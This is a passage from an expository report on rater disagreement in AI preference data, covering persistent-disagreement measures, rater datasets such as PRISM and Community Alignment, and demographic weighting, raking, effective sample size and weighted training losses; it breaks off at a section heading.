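Persistent disagreement is therefore twice the gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves. If two raters disagree 50 percent of the time and a single rater changes their answer 15 percent of the time, it is 2 × (0.50 − 0.15) = 0.70. (The 15 percent is only an illustration, since real raters' inconsistency has to be measured.)

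The figure measures how much stable disagreement there is, but not how many groups there are. A value of 0.70 could come from two equal camps whose members pick their favorite 92 percent of the time, or from two camps of 35 percent each whose members always pick their favorite, with the other 30 percent choosing at random. Asking every rater four times would help distinguish these cases, because about 11 percent of raters would split their answers two and two in the second case, but only about 3 percent in the first.

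The derivation assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of the first, given that rater's lean. This assumption fails if raters remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose all raters are undecided, but half of them do this. The rate of changed answers falls from 50 to 25 percent, and the formula gives a persistent disagreement of 0.5 when the true value is zero. A developer can reduce the problem by leaving time between the two questions and mixing them with other questions. But if the delay is long enough for people to change their minds, the formula will underestimate how much they disagreed at any one time.

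### What a "no preference" option adds

A developer cannot use repeats alone to tell a rater who is torn between two answers from one who doesn't care, since both answer inconsistently. A "no preference" option measures α directly but leaves τ unknown, so a developer needs both repeats and the option. In the 0.70 example, α could be anything up to 30 percent. If 30 percent of responses are "no preference", the rest must come from two firm camps of 35 percent each. If nobody uses the option, the changed answers come from raters who have preferences but waver.

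Letting raters report no preference also protects the average direction, which forced choices can distort when raters without a preference don't pick each response equally often. Suppose 27 percent of raters want A, 33 percent want B, and 40 percent have no preference but pick A 70 percent of the time, perhaps because it is longer. A then wins 55 percent of the choices, although more raters want B. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if the size of this bias is unknown, forced choices don't even determine the average direction.

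A single button still records the same response from people who find two answers equally good and people who can't compare them or refuse to try. Separate buttons would distinguish these cases.

### How many judgments this takes

Saravanan and colleagues also derive sample sizes for sorting pairs of answers into three classes: those to treat as noise, those that call for personalization, and those that need further questions. The sorting depends on whether τ and α exceed chosen thresholds. If every true value is at least Γ from its threshold, and the developer accepts a probability δ of any mistake across Q pairs, the number of judgments that suffices for each pair is

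c × ln(6Q/δ) / Γ²

where c is 32 for raters asked twice, 128 for single forced choices, and 2 for judgments with a "no preference" option. For one pair, with Γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 15,300 raters asked twice, 61,300 single choices and 960 judgments with the option. Few developers could afford that for even one pair.

These numbers come from a worst-case inequality, and rougher estimates need far less data. In the 0.70 example, asking 100 raters twice would give a margin of error of about ±0.14, if the average direction is already well known from single choices. Small samples of single choices also bias the simplest estimate of τ downward, by (1 − μ²) divided by the number of choices. With 50 choices and an even split, the bias is 0.02, and the paper gives a correction.

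The paper's experiments are all synthetic. The main one used 360 simulated pairs, 120 from each class, with the same mix of average directions in every class. Each pair had 512 single choices and up to 64 judgments of each richer kind. Repeated questions identified the pairs with firm camps but did not distinguish missing preferences from noise. The "no preference" option identified missing preferences but did not distinguish firm camps from noise. Only the combination reliably identified all three classes. Because the simulated raters followed the model exactly, these results confirm the algebra but not the assumption that real people answer repeated questions independently.

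### Average utility and the variance of preferences

Shirali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, starting instead from a population of user types with different utilities. They prove that no method can reliably rank answers by average utility from anonymous comparisons. In one proof, they multiply everyone's utilities by 100 and add 99 indifferent people for each original person. The average utilities stay the same, but 99 percent of the choices are now coin tosses. As the multiplier and the share of indifferent people grow, the data approach pure coin tosses whatever the true ranking was, so no fixed number of comparisons can guarantee a result better than a guess. The distortion bound for one comparison per person avoids this problem only because it assumes every utility lies between 0 and 1.

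Shirali and colleagues show that M-estimators also fail to estimate how much utilities vary, a less ambitious goal that would still help to correct the training objective. M-estimators choose the value that minimizes a total penalty over the dataset, and they include most practical learning methods. In a large anonymous dataset, the penalty depends on the population only through the share of people who choose each answer in each pair. Two populations with the same shares on every pair therefore lead to the same estimate, even if preferences vary much more in one of them.

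A developer can get around this result by linking two judgments by the same rater, even if they are about different questions. The developer trains a model to predict how likely one person is to make both choices, then applies it to the case where the two questions are identical, which in effect predicts how a person would answer the same question twice even though no rater was asked to repeat one.

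Turning that prediction into a variance of utilities requires an approximation, which divides the variance of people's choice probabilities by the squared slope of the logistic curve. The approximation works best for mild preferences. For the two camps with strong preferences, which pick their favorite 92 percent of the time, it gives 0.175/0.0625 = 2.8, less than half the true variance of the utility difference, which is about 5.9.

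If every user type judges every pair, a method that trains the language model directly can converge on the right policy. But Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct method that does so must discard every pair on which the types disagree. They tested the idea on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels matched the true average on 89.6 percent of test pairs, compared with 93.9 percent for one trained on unanimous labels.

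This approach wastes a lot of data when there are many types. If a pair splits every type evenly, one rater from each of three types will all agree a quarter of the time, but with ten types they will all agree only about once in 500 tries. Training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores would use all the data, but the developer would need to know each rater's type and have enough judgments from every type.

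### Choosing among three answers

Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each rater to pick a favorite from three answers rather than two. In theory, one such choice per rater is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem, which they take from a 2012 econometrics result by Fox and colleagues, assumes that utilities are weighted sums of known features and that choices follow the three-answer version of the Bradley–Terry model. It also requires that the answers vary enough and that the selection of answers shown to each rater does not depend on that rater's tastes.

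Asking raters to choose among three answers can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons do not. Suppose half the raters want long answers and half want short ones, and each rater prefers their favorite to a medium-length answer 95 percent of the time. Every pair splits 50–50. When raters choose among all three, however, about 48 percent choose the long answer, 48 percent the short one and 5 percent the medium one. Identical raters who were indifferent between each pair would also split every pair 50–50, but under the model they would choose each of the three answers a third of the time.

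This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed choice model. Identical people who wanted long answers on some days and short ones on others would also produce the 48–5–48 pattern, and researchers could detect this only by asking the same people again.

The practical gain so far is modest. In a simulation with three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, Chidambaram and colleagues grouped raters by their likely type and trained a model for each group. Comparing three options instead of two raised accuracy for the opposites from 51.5 and 55.0 percent to 58.4 percent each, but lowered it for the third personality from 65.1 to 63.4 percent. Models trained with the true personality labels and plenty of data reached 71 to 77 percent.

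Two ordinary comparisons per rater can also be enough to learn the entire distribution of preferences. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* for raters whose utilities are weighted sums of features, if the developer can choose comparisons that test any combination of features. One comparison per rater reveals the average weights but not their spread, unless it also records whether the preference is strong. Developers discard that information when they reduce graded ratings to wins and losses.

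Ge and colleagues' result for one comparison is compatible with the finding by Shirali and colleagues that average utility is unlearnable, because Ge and colleagues give every rater's set of weights the same overall size. Nobody can then care 100 times as much as anyone else, which rules out the dilution argument. Whether one comparison per person is enough to find the best answer on average depends on whether it is reasonable to treat everyone's stakes as equal.

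### What to record

A rater identifier is the easiest information to add because it requires no extra judgments. A random code is enough to link one person's choices, and a developer who deletes it cannot recover the link later. Ge and colleagues report that preference datasets typically don't keep identifiers.

Repeats cost more, but a developer can estimate how much of the disagreement in a dataset is persistent with only three judgments per pair. One rater could judge each pair twice and a second rater could judge it once. With 1,000 such pairs, or 3,000 judgments, and the disagreement rates from the 0.70 example, the estimate of average persistent disagreement would have a margin of error of about ±0.08. Both the repeats and the ordinary comparisons should include a "no preference" option, ideally with separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare".

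Saravanan and colleagues point out that persistent disagreement can come from raters who consistently interpret the task differently, as well as from raters with different values. If half the raters think "better" means more accurate and half think it means more polite, they will look like two groups with different values until someone clarifies the instructions. Asking raters for a short written reason on some of the contested pairs would help detect this.

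## Rater datasets: how far people differ and what explains it

A few public datasets record who made each judgment, along with that person's age, education and other traits, which most preference datasets discard. Researchers can use these datasets to measure how much raters disagree and how much of the disagreement follows demographic lines. Demographic weighting, a basic polling tool, can help only to the extent that disagreement follows those lines.

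### Safety ratings of 1,340 conversations

An early dataset of this kind had unusually many raters per item. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analyzed 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unacceptable reply. Between 60 and 104 of the 252 raters, who were in the United States and India, judged each conversation. Each rater answered a list of questions about possible harms, and a single "unsafe" answer made that rater's overall judgment unsafe.

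In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. Of 104 American raters, 61 judged this unsafe, 35 judged it safe, and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70 percent judged it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. Because the groups are small, the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points.

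Homan and colleagues fitted Bayesian multilevel models, which estimate the effects of raters' traits while allowing for differences between individual raters and between conversations. They found intersectional effects, meaning that combinations of traits had effects that the separate traits did not predict. Race and gender interacted strongly, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women, and education had a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters. But the pool included only ten Indigenous raters, so the education finding comes from comparing very small groups.

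### PRISM

PRISM covers far more people, but only one rater took part in each conversation. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The British and American samples, about 300 people each, roughly match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The rest came from 33 smaller national studies. Everyone spoke English, and the full sample leans White, Western and educated.

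Each rater filled in a survey and then held about six conversations on subjects they chose, including two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message in each conversation. The rater scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. This produced 68,371 scored answers.

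In the survey, people largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They agreed much less about whether a model should reflect their own values. The average rating for this was 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of the models also depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. It is unclear how much of this reflects different preferences. Raters wrote their own questions, so groups may have asked about different things. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

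Kirk and colleagues also simulated small panels choosing one model for everybody. In the American data, panels of 100 White people tended to choose better, on average across the population, than representative panels of the same size, but worse for people who were not White. Even the most popular model was the rater's favorite only 45 percent of the time.

### Community Alignment

Raters can only disagree about the answers they see, so someone who wants a religious reply to a message about bereavement can't express that wish by choosing among four secular ones. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to test how often this happens. For each everyday request, people chose among a standard Llama answer and three prepared ones: two reflecting opposite values, such as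 traditional and secular, and one balanced answer.

Within every country, people's preferences spread widely around the balanced answer, but the answers of 21 language models did not. In English, nearly all of them leaned toward secular values and self-expression, in a range that covered only 41 percent of people's preferences. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, instead of drawing four independently, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent.

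They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten raters responded to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see people disagree about the same answers. Answers designed to reflect different values will divide people more often than the answers a chatbot normally gives, so the disagreement rate depends on the answers as well as the raters.

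### What developers disclose about their raters

Meta says it hired the raters for its Community Alignment dataset through a data-labeling platform, paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education, and gave them training and attention tests. Subsets containing 2,215 of these raters are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness, released in 2022, are much less informative. According to Zhang and colleagues, they contain 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, with no record of who made each one.

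Both are research datasets, and neither contains information on who rates answers for the company's current chatbots. Outsiders therefore cannot use them to work out how much a commercial model's raters differ from its users.

### How much demographic traits explain

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how well raters' traits explain their judgments in ten datasets. Their regressions split the variation in ratings into variation explained by raters' traits, variation from differences between the texts, and a remainder. Traits explained between 0.5 and 10.6 percent of all variation.

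That range slightly understates how much traits explain disagreement, because the total also includes differences between texts, and raters may all agree that one email is ruder than another. The last column of the table uses Hu and Collier's figures to remove those differences.

| What people judged | Traits recorded | Share of all variation | Share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
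| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% | 4% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 5% |
| Irony in online posts | Demographics | 9.1% | 11% |
| Social acceptability of behavior | Demographics | 9.7% | 15% |
| Toxicity of online comments | Demographics, attitudes, habits | 10.6% | 14% |
| US presidential vote, 2012 | Demographics, attitudes, habits | 71.9% | 71.9% |

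Hu and Collier attribute the high figure for voting to political polarization. Their regression also included voters' attitudes, which are much closer to the vote than age or schooling are. Traits predict other opinions less well. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that among respondents to a long-running American survey, political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks.

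The same paper shows why developers shouldn't estimate these percentages with simulated raters. When language models answered as people with given traits, political views explained up to 67 percent of the variation in confidence in banks, so demographic weighting would seem to work far better in a simulated pool than it does with real people.

More detailed information about raters can explain more of the variation in their responses. In *iNews* (2025), a dataset of emotional reactions to news, the news item alone explained 13.1 percent of the variation in how strongly people reacted. Adding an extensive set of personal variables raised this to 28.6 percent. But developers can weight raters' feedback only by traits whose distribution in the population is known, which rules out most of these variables.

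People chose between options only in the vote, and none of these datasets records preferences between chatbot answers. They are still the closest available evidence on how far raters' traits explain their ratings of text.

### Predicting the ratings of new people

A pollster uses a sample to estimate the views of similar people outside it. Testing predictions for new raters is closer to this than running a regression on existing ones. Estimating people's views this way also risks the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that a group's average describes its individual members.

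Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, studied 5,002 American raters who had judged whether online comments were toxic. Their baseline model learned each rater's habits from that person's own ratings. They then added components shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random. For women, the accuracy score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the random ones, and no group showed a significant gain. However, the experiment shows only that traits add little when the model already has some of each person's ratings.

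In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and chatbot safety. The safety ratings came from one of the datasets that Homan and colleagues had analyzed. Giving the model raters' age, gender, race and education barely improved its predictions on any of the five tasks when the raters were not in its training data.

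Demographic traits did improve predictions when the raters had also appeared in training, but mainly for people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. The gain nearly disappeared for people who shared a common profile, so the model was apparently using the combination to identify individuals. A developer who tests a demographic model on raters from its training data could easily mistake this gain for evidence that the model has learned how groups differ.

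The evidence is mixed. The 2025 paper cites work by Fleisig and colleagues in which traits improved predictions and rater identifiers did not. Traits also seem to matter more when a text concerns the rater's own group, as when gay raters judge homophobic comments. The lynching conversation fits that pattern, which an average over thousands of ordinary texts would hide.

Groups based on behavior predict ratings better than demographic groups. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and describe the values behind them, then grouped people with similar descriptions into clusters. Two clusters kept 60 percent of the useful information in the individual ratings on chatbot safety, and 51 percent on American opinion questions. Three of the four larger datasets recorded demographic traits, but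 these predicted ratings well only for the opinion questions, where party politics matters. For chatbot answers, the PRISM results were too noisy to show which kind of group predicts ratings better.

These clusters approximate preference groups better than any census category does. But assigning someone to a cluster requires some of that person's ratings, and nobody knows what share of the population belongs to each cluster.

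For chatbot answers, even individual differences are hard to find. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward model into a part shared by all raters and an adjustment for each rater. The model was fitted to PRISM and to 200 raters from Community Alignment, who had made a median of 225 comparisons each. On Community Alignment, the shared part correctly predicted about 67 percent of new choices, 3 percentage points more than the original reward model. The personal adjustments added no accuracy, and the result was the same on PRISM.

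The method can detect strong individual preferences. When the researchers added artificial preferences to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. The method could still have missed weaker preferences, or preferences that the underlying reward model doesn't represent.

These results seem to conflict with *Beyond Demographics*, where knowing who the rater was helped a great deal. The difference is probably partly because the earlier tasks used rating scales. Some people call nearly everything offensive, and a model can learn that habit from a rater's identifier, but the habit cancels out when the same people choose between two answers.

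### What weighting by traits can correct

Suppose a developer divides the pool into cells by age, gender and education, and weights each cell to its share of the population. The error in the pool's original average has two parts:

error = sum over cells of (pool share − population share) × pool's average in the cell
 + sum over cells of population share × (pool's average in the cell − true average in the cell)

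Weighting corrects the mix of groups in a rater pool, but not differences between raters and other people in the same group. In a hypothetical population that is half young and half old, 60 percent of the young and 40 percent of the old want short answers, so 50 percent do overall. The rater pool is 80 percent young, and because paid raters are in a hurry, 75 percent of its young members and 55 percent of its old members want short answers. The unweighted result is 71 percent. Weighting by age lowers it to 65 percent, removing 6 of the 21 points of error. Weighting by age can't remove the other 15 points, which come from the raters' hurry.

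Even a perfect estimate for a cell describes a mixture of people with different preferences. In this example, forty percent of the young don't want short answers, so a chatbot that gave short answers to everyone under 40 would go against their preference. A cell whose members disagree is not a preference group. Weighting the cell correctly gives its average member the right influence, but it doesn't help a minority within the cell or a preference group spread thinly across every cell.

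### Why a small effect can still matter

Demographic weighting can still be useful, because a trait that barely helps to predict individuals' opinions can shift a population's average. If two groups are equal in size and opinion overall is evenly split, group membership explains a share of the variation equal to the square of the gap between the groups. With a 34-point gap, as in the lynching example, it explains only about 12 percent of the variation. A trait that explains 1.4 percent still corresponds to a gap of about 12 points.

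Individual differences between raters tend to average out as a random pool grows, but the error from having groups in the wrong proportions does not. That error equals the gap between the groups' ratings multiplied by the error in their shares. Suppose a chatbot's users are half Black and half White, but its rater pool is 80 percent White. With the percentages from the lynching example, 43 percent of the pool would call the conversation unsafe, compared with 53 percent of the users. Correcting the proportions would therefore turn a minority into a majority, even though race explains only an eighth of the variation.

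With a gap of 5 points, the same imbalance would move the result by only 1.5 points, which matters only when opinion is almost evenly divided. Real group differences are sometimes large enough to affect overall results. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, a project that compares how demographic groups rank language models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups.

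Weighting by demographics is therefore worth trying when the rater pool is badly unbalanced and the question divides people along demographic lines. Even if demographics predict individual ratings poorly, that is not a good reason to reject weighting. Comparing average ratings across demographic cells on the kind of question the developer cares about is a better test.

### How often raters contradict themselves

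Some of the unexplained variation may be noise that no trait could explain. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. They counted a pair of scores as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, 36 percent were inconsistent.

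The paper also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20 percent unless a few consistent raters supplied most of the pairs, so the overall rate is safer to use.

Some reversals are extreme. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to one wording of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another wording. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical PRISM answers and judged that 57 percent were non-attitudes, given by people with no real opinion. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the percentage does not apply to ratings in general.

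In PluriHarms, some pairs were the same request in different words. Raters' two scores were within 15 points of each other on 71 percent of these pairs and more than 30 points apart on 17 percent. A rater's scores can shift without reversing their choices. Someone feeling generous may score every answer 20 points higher and still prefer the same one. Slider scores therefore probably overstate the inconsistency in the comparisons used to train reward models.

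General wishes seem to be steadier than individual judgments. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM raters after two years and showed them their earlier descriptions of how an AI should behave. Ninety-two percent agreed that the description still fitted, though it is easy to agree with one's own words. The same people also scored and ranked four models right after talking to them. The model they scored highest was the one they ranked first in only 69 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

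Discarding inconsistent raters can change the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results toward permissiveness. Severe raters may also appear more consistent because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to vary. In that case, discarding inconsistent raters would remove lenient views along with the noise. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so weighting raters by those traits would not solve the problem either.

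Raters may also split their votes between answers that most of them find acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79 percent of 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. The researchers take this as evidence of several culturally valid views. But the raters accepted 65 percent of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce the same result on about 80 percent of prompts. It is safer to conclude that people often find several answers good enough, and that a forced choice between two of those reveals little about their values.

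Disagreement between raters is therefore weak evidence of pluralism on its own. Saravanan and colleagues' formula would show how much of it is persistent, but it needs several raters and repeated judgments for the same pairs of answers. PRISM has only accidental repeats and one rater per conversation, so its data cannot show how much of the disagreement is persistent.

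## Weighting raters to match a population, and what it costs

Developers who know which groups their raters belong to can correct a pool that doesn't match the population by giving some raters more weight than others. Suppose a chatbot's users fall into three groups that make up 60, 25 and 15 percent of the total, but a pool of 1,000 raters has 900, 80 and 20 people from those groups. Asked to choose between answers A and B, 60 percent of the largest group prefer A, compared with 40 percent of the middle group and 20 percent of the smallest. Overall, 49 percent of users prefer A, but 57.6 percent of the pool does, so a reward model trained on the raw choices would rank A first even though a narrow majority of users prefer B.

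### Poststratification weights

The standard correction gives every rater in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

| Group | Share of population | Raters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 60% | 900 | 0.67 |
| Middle | 25% | 80 | 3.13 |
| Smallest | 15% | 20 | 7.5 |

Each group's total weight now matches its share of the population, and one rater from the smallest group has as much influence as 11 from the largest. If each group's raters are typical of that group, the weighted result is 49 percent. Averaging the three groups' results, weighted by population share, gives the same number.

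The method assumes that, within a cell, people who rated resemble people who did not. More formally, poststratification treats the respondents in each cell as a simple random sample of everyone in it (Gelman, 2007, *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*). Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a guide to Meta's weighting software, add that everyone in the target population must have had some chance of taking part. We, for example, can't make an English-speaking rater pool represent people who don't speak English by weighting it.

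Even careful polls rely on this assumption. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes a survey of 8,512 randomly recruited American adults. The response rate was 3 percent, counting refusals and dropouts at every stage.

The population shares can also be wrong. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared a million fictional Korean profiles with official statistics on sex, age and province. A subgroup's share could be off by up to 1.81 percentage points against the resident register for April 2026, and by up to 0.56 points against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The two sources cover different dates and different people, since the register includes Koreans living abroad. Developers may have more trouble getting the shares right, because no official statistics describe a chatbot's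 users.

### Raking when only the totals are known

Weighting raters by combinations of traits requires the population share of every combination. A developer may know how users divide by group and by age, but not how many older users belong to the smallest group. Raking requires only the totals for each trait. It adjusts the weights to match one trait's totals at a time and repeats until all the totals match.

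Suppose half of users are under 40, but 800 of the 1,000 raters are under 40. Of those 800, 740 belong to the largest group, 50 to the middle one and 10 to the smallest.

1. Weighting by group brings the groups to 60/25/15, but people under 40 still have 72 percent of the total weight.
2. Weighting by age brings their share to 50 percent, but shifts the groups to 53/28/19.
3. Weighting by group again restores 60/25/15 and leaves people under 40 with 52 percent. A few more rounds bring both sets of totals into line.

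Under the final weights, 74 percent of the smallest group is over 40, but that figure did not come from a census. Raking changes the totals but keeps the pool's association between age and group, which may differ from the population's. In the Korean data, raking reduced the largest possible error in a subgroup's share from 1.81 to 0.73 points, while weighting every cell separately eliminated it. Sarig and colleagues therefore advise against relying on raked weights to study a single subgroup. Pollsters often compromise by matching the population on pairs of traits. Pew Research Center uses age with gender and party with race, among other pairs.

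### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because the result depends more on a few people. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish expresses the loss as an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

The weights in the example add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to 400 for the largest group, 781 for the middle group and 1,125 for the smallest, or about 2,306 in total. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/2,306, or about 434. For an evenly divided question, the margin of error grows from ±3.1 to ±4.7 points.

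Weighting is worth the loss here because it removes 8.6 points of bias. In this pool, it improves the overall estimate whenever it removes more than about 1.8 points.

Suppose the smallest group is really three groups that want different things, each with 5 percent of the population. They have 14, 4 and 2 raters, so their weights are 3.57, 12.5 and 25. The effective sample falls to about 309 and the margin of error grows to ±5.6 points. If either of the two raters in the last group changes their mind, the overall result moves by 2.5 points.

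The weights give that group its proper influence but add no information about what its members want. If the members are evenly divided, two chosen at random will agree half the time, making the group look unanimous.

Kish's formula holds under conditions that Sarig and colleagues spell out. The answers must be uncorrelated and equally variable, the weights must have no relationship to the answers, and the weights must be fixed in advance. Each condition can fail with raters:

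- Forty comparisons by one person are correlated, so the formula should count raters, not comparisons.
- Groups that mostly agree vary less than divided ones. In the three-group example, the smallest group leans 80 to 20, and the true margin is about ±4.2 points instead of ±4.7. If the largest group were unanimous and the others evenly split, the true margin would be ±4.3 and the formula would give ±3.8.
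- Weights depend on who happens to take part. In seven CBS polls with identical designs from the last week of the 1988 presidential campaign, the weighting factor for men ranged from 1.10 to 1.27, Gelman reports.

Analysts can account for changing weights by repeating the whole weighting procedure on many resamples of the data. *weightflow* (Ferreira, 2026) describes software that does this. In a simulation that Gelman cites, the true standard error of one estimate was 2.2 points. Ignoring the weights gave a standard error of 1.2 points, while a resampling method that accounted for the weighting procedure gave 2.1.

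### More traits or fuller cells

Gelman's paper begins, "Survey weighting is a mess," and much of the difficulty is in choosing which traits to use. The assumption about cells becomes more believable as a developer includes more of the traits that affect both who takes part and what they prefer. But every added trait multiplies the number of cells. Gelman describes an analysis with 64 demographic categories in each of 50 states, or 3,200 cells. A pool of 1,000 raters would leave at least 2,200 of them empty.

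An empty cell has nobody to receive its weight. Analysts usually merge it with a similar cell or fall back on raking, according to Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*. Merging brings back the bias that the finer cells were supposed to remove, and raking on many traits can produce highly variable weights. (Multilevel models avoid both by estimating thin cells partly from the rest of the data.)

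These decisions take considerable judgment. Gelman's team weighted a New York City survey by some combinations of traits and left out others to keep the weights from varying too much. They then compared the weighted results with census figures, such as the share of residents who owned their homes, to look for signs of problems with the weighting.

In the running example, splitting the smallest group into three subgroups cuts the effective sample from 434 to 309, so the split improves the overall estimate only if it removes more than about 1.5 points of bias. Before the split, the subgroup with 14 raters supplies 70 percent of the group's answers, although it should supply a third. If the two smaller subgroups agree with each other, correcting this removes enough bias only when their support for A differs from the larger subgroup's by more than about 28 points. With a smaller gap, the split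 makes the overall estimate worse. It may still be necessary if the developer wants each subgroup to have its fair share of influence.

Weighting on one trait that predicts people's answers can help far more than weighting on several that don't. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) tested weighting on volunteers recruited online, who resemble paid raters more closely than a random sample does. Across 24 questions with known answers, the average error was 8.4 points before weighting. Raking on demographics reduced it to only 7.7 points, and adding political traits reduced it to 6.3. The margin of error barely changed and sometimes shrank. However, these samples had at least 2,000 people, and raking needs enough people in each group it matches, though not in each combination of groups.

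For chatbot answers, the equivalent of party affiliation might be how people use the chatbot or whether they prefer brief replies. A developer could measure these traits among its own users and weight raters by them, which would probably help more than adding another census category.

### Trimming large weights

Pollsters often limit the largest weights. Pew Research Center trims its weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles. Song and Hong report that standards for South Korean election polls keep the weighting ratios for sex, age and region between 0.7 and 1.5. All three weights in the original example fall outside that range, so a pollster with that sample would have to find more people.

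Trimming makes the estimate steadier but moves it back toward the unweighted result. Ferreira describes Potter's method, which chooses the limit that minimizes the estimated sum of variance and squared bias. The table applies the same criterion to the five-group pool, assuming that 20 percent of each small group prefer A. "Typical error" is the square root of that sum.

| Largest weight allowed | Effective sample | Influence of the group with two raters | Average estimate for A | Typical error |
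|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 309 | 5.0% | 49.0% | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 470 | 2.1% | 50.2% | 2.6 points |
| 3.57 (99th percentile) | 591 | 0.8% | 51.5% | 3.2 points |
| All weights equal | 1,000 | 0.2% | 57.6% | 8.7 points |

Of these four options, a limit of 10 gives the most accurate overall estimate, but it reduces the smallest group's influence by more than half. Trimming at the 99th percentile, an ordinary choice for a large poll, reduces that influence by five-sixths. The best limit also depends on what the small groups want, which is hard to learn from two or four people. If weighting was meant to give small groups a fair say, overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much to trim.

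### Putting weights into the training objective

In preference training, multiplying each comparison's loss by the rater's weight has the same effect as weighting a poll. With a single pair of answers, A leads by ln(0.576/0.424), or 0.31, in the raw pool and trails by 0.04 in the weighted pool.

Raters also make different numbers of comparisons. Sana and colleagues extracted 57,750 pairs from 1,394 PRISM raters, or about 41 each. Suppose every rater in the example makes 40 comparisons, except that one of the two people with a weight of 25 makes 400. If the developer multiplies every comparison by its rater's weight, that person supplies a fifth of the total training signal. Sana and colleagues prevent this by averaging each rater's penalties first:

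loss = sum over raters of (weight × rater's average penalty) / sum of weights

The prolific rater's influence then returns to 2.5 percent, in line with the principle of "one person, one voice". But if a rater with a weight of 25 makes only one comparison, that comparison carries all of the rater's influence. It would count 1,500 times as much as one comparison by a typical member of the largest group, so a minimum number of comparisons per rater seems sensible.

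Computers process comparisons in small batches, and Sana and colleagues divide each batch's weighted loss by the batch's total weight to keep the size of training steps stable. Their weights come from a lottery for choosing citizens' panels, but with very uneven weights, this division would reduce the influence of the most heavily weighted raters. In a batch of 32 from the five-group pool, with 40 comparisons per rater, a comparison with a weight of 25 nearly doubles the total weight, so dividing by that total shrinks the comparison's effect. The group with two raters ends up with about 3 percent of the influence instead of 5. Developers can avoid this by drawing raters in proportion to their weights, picking one of each drawn rater's comparisons at random, and treating all the drawn comparisons equally.

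### PAIR

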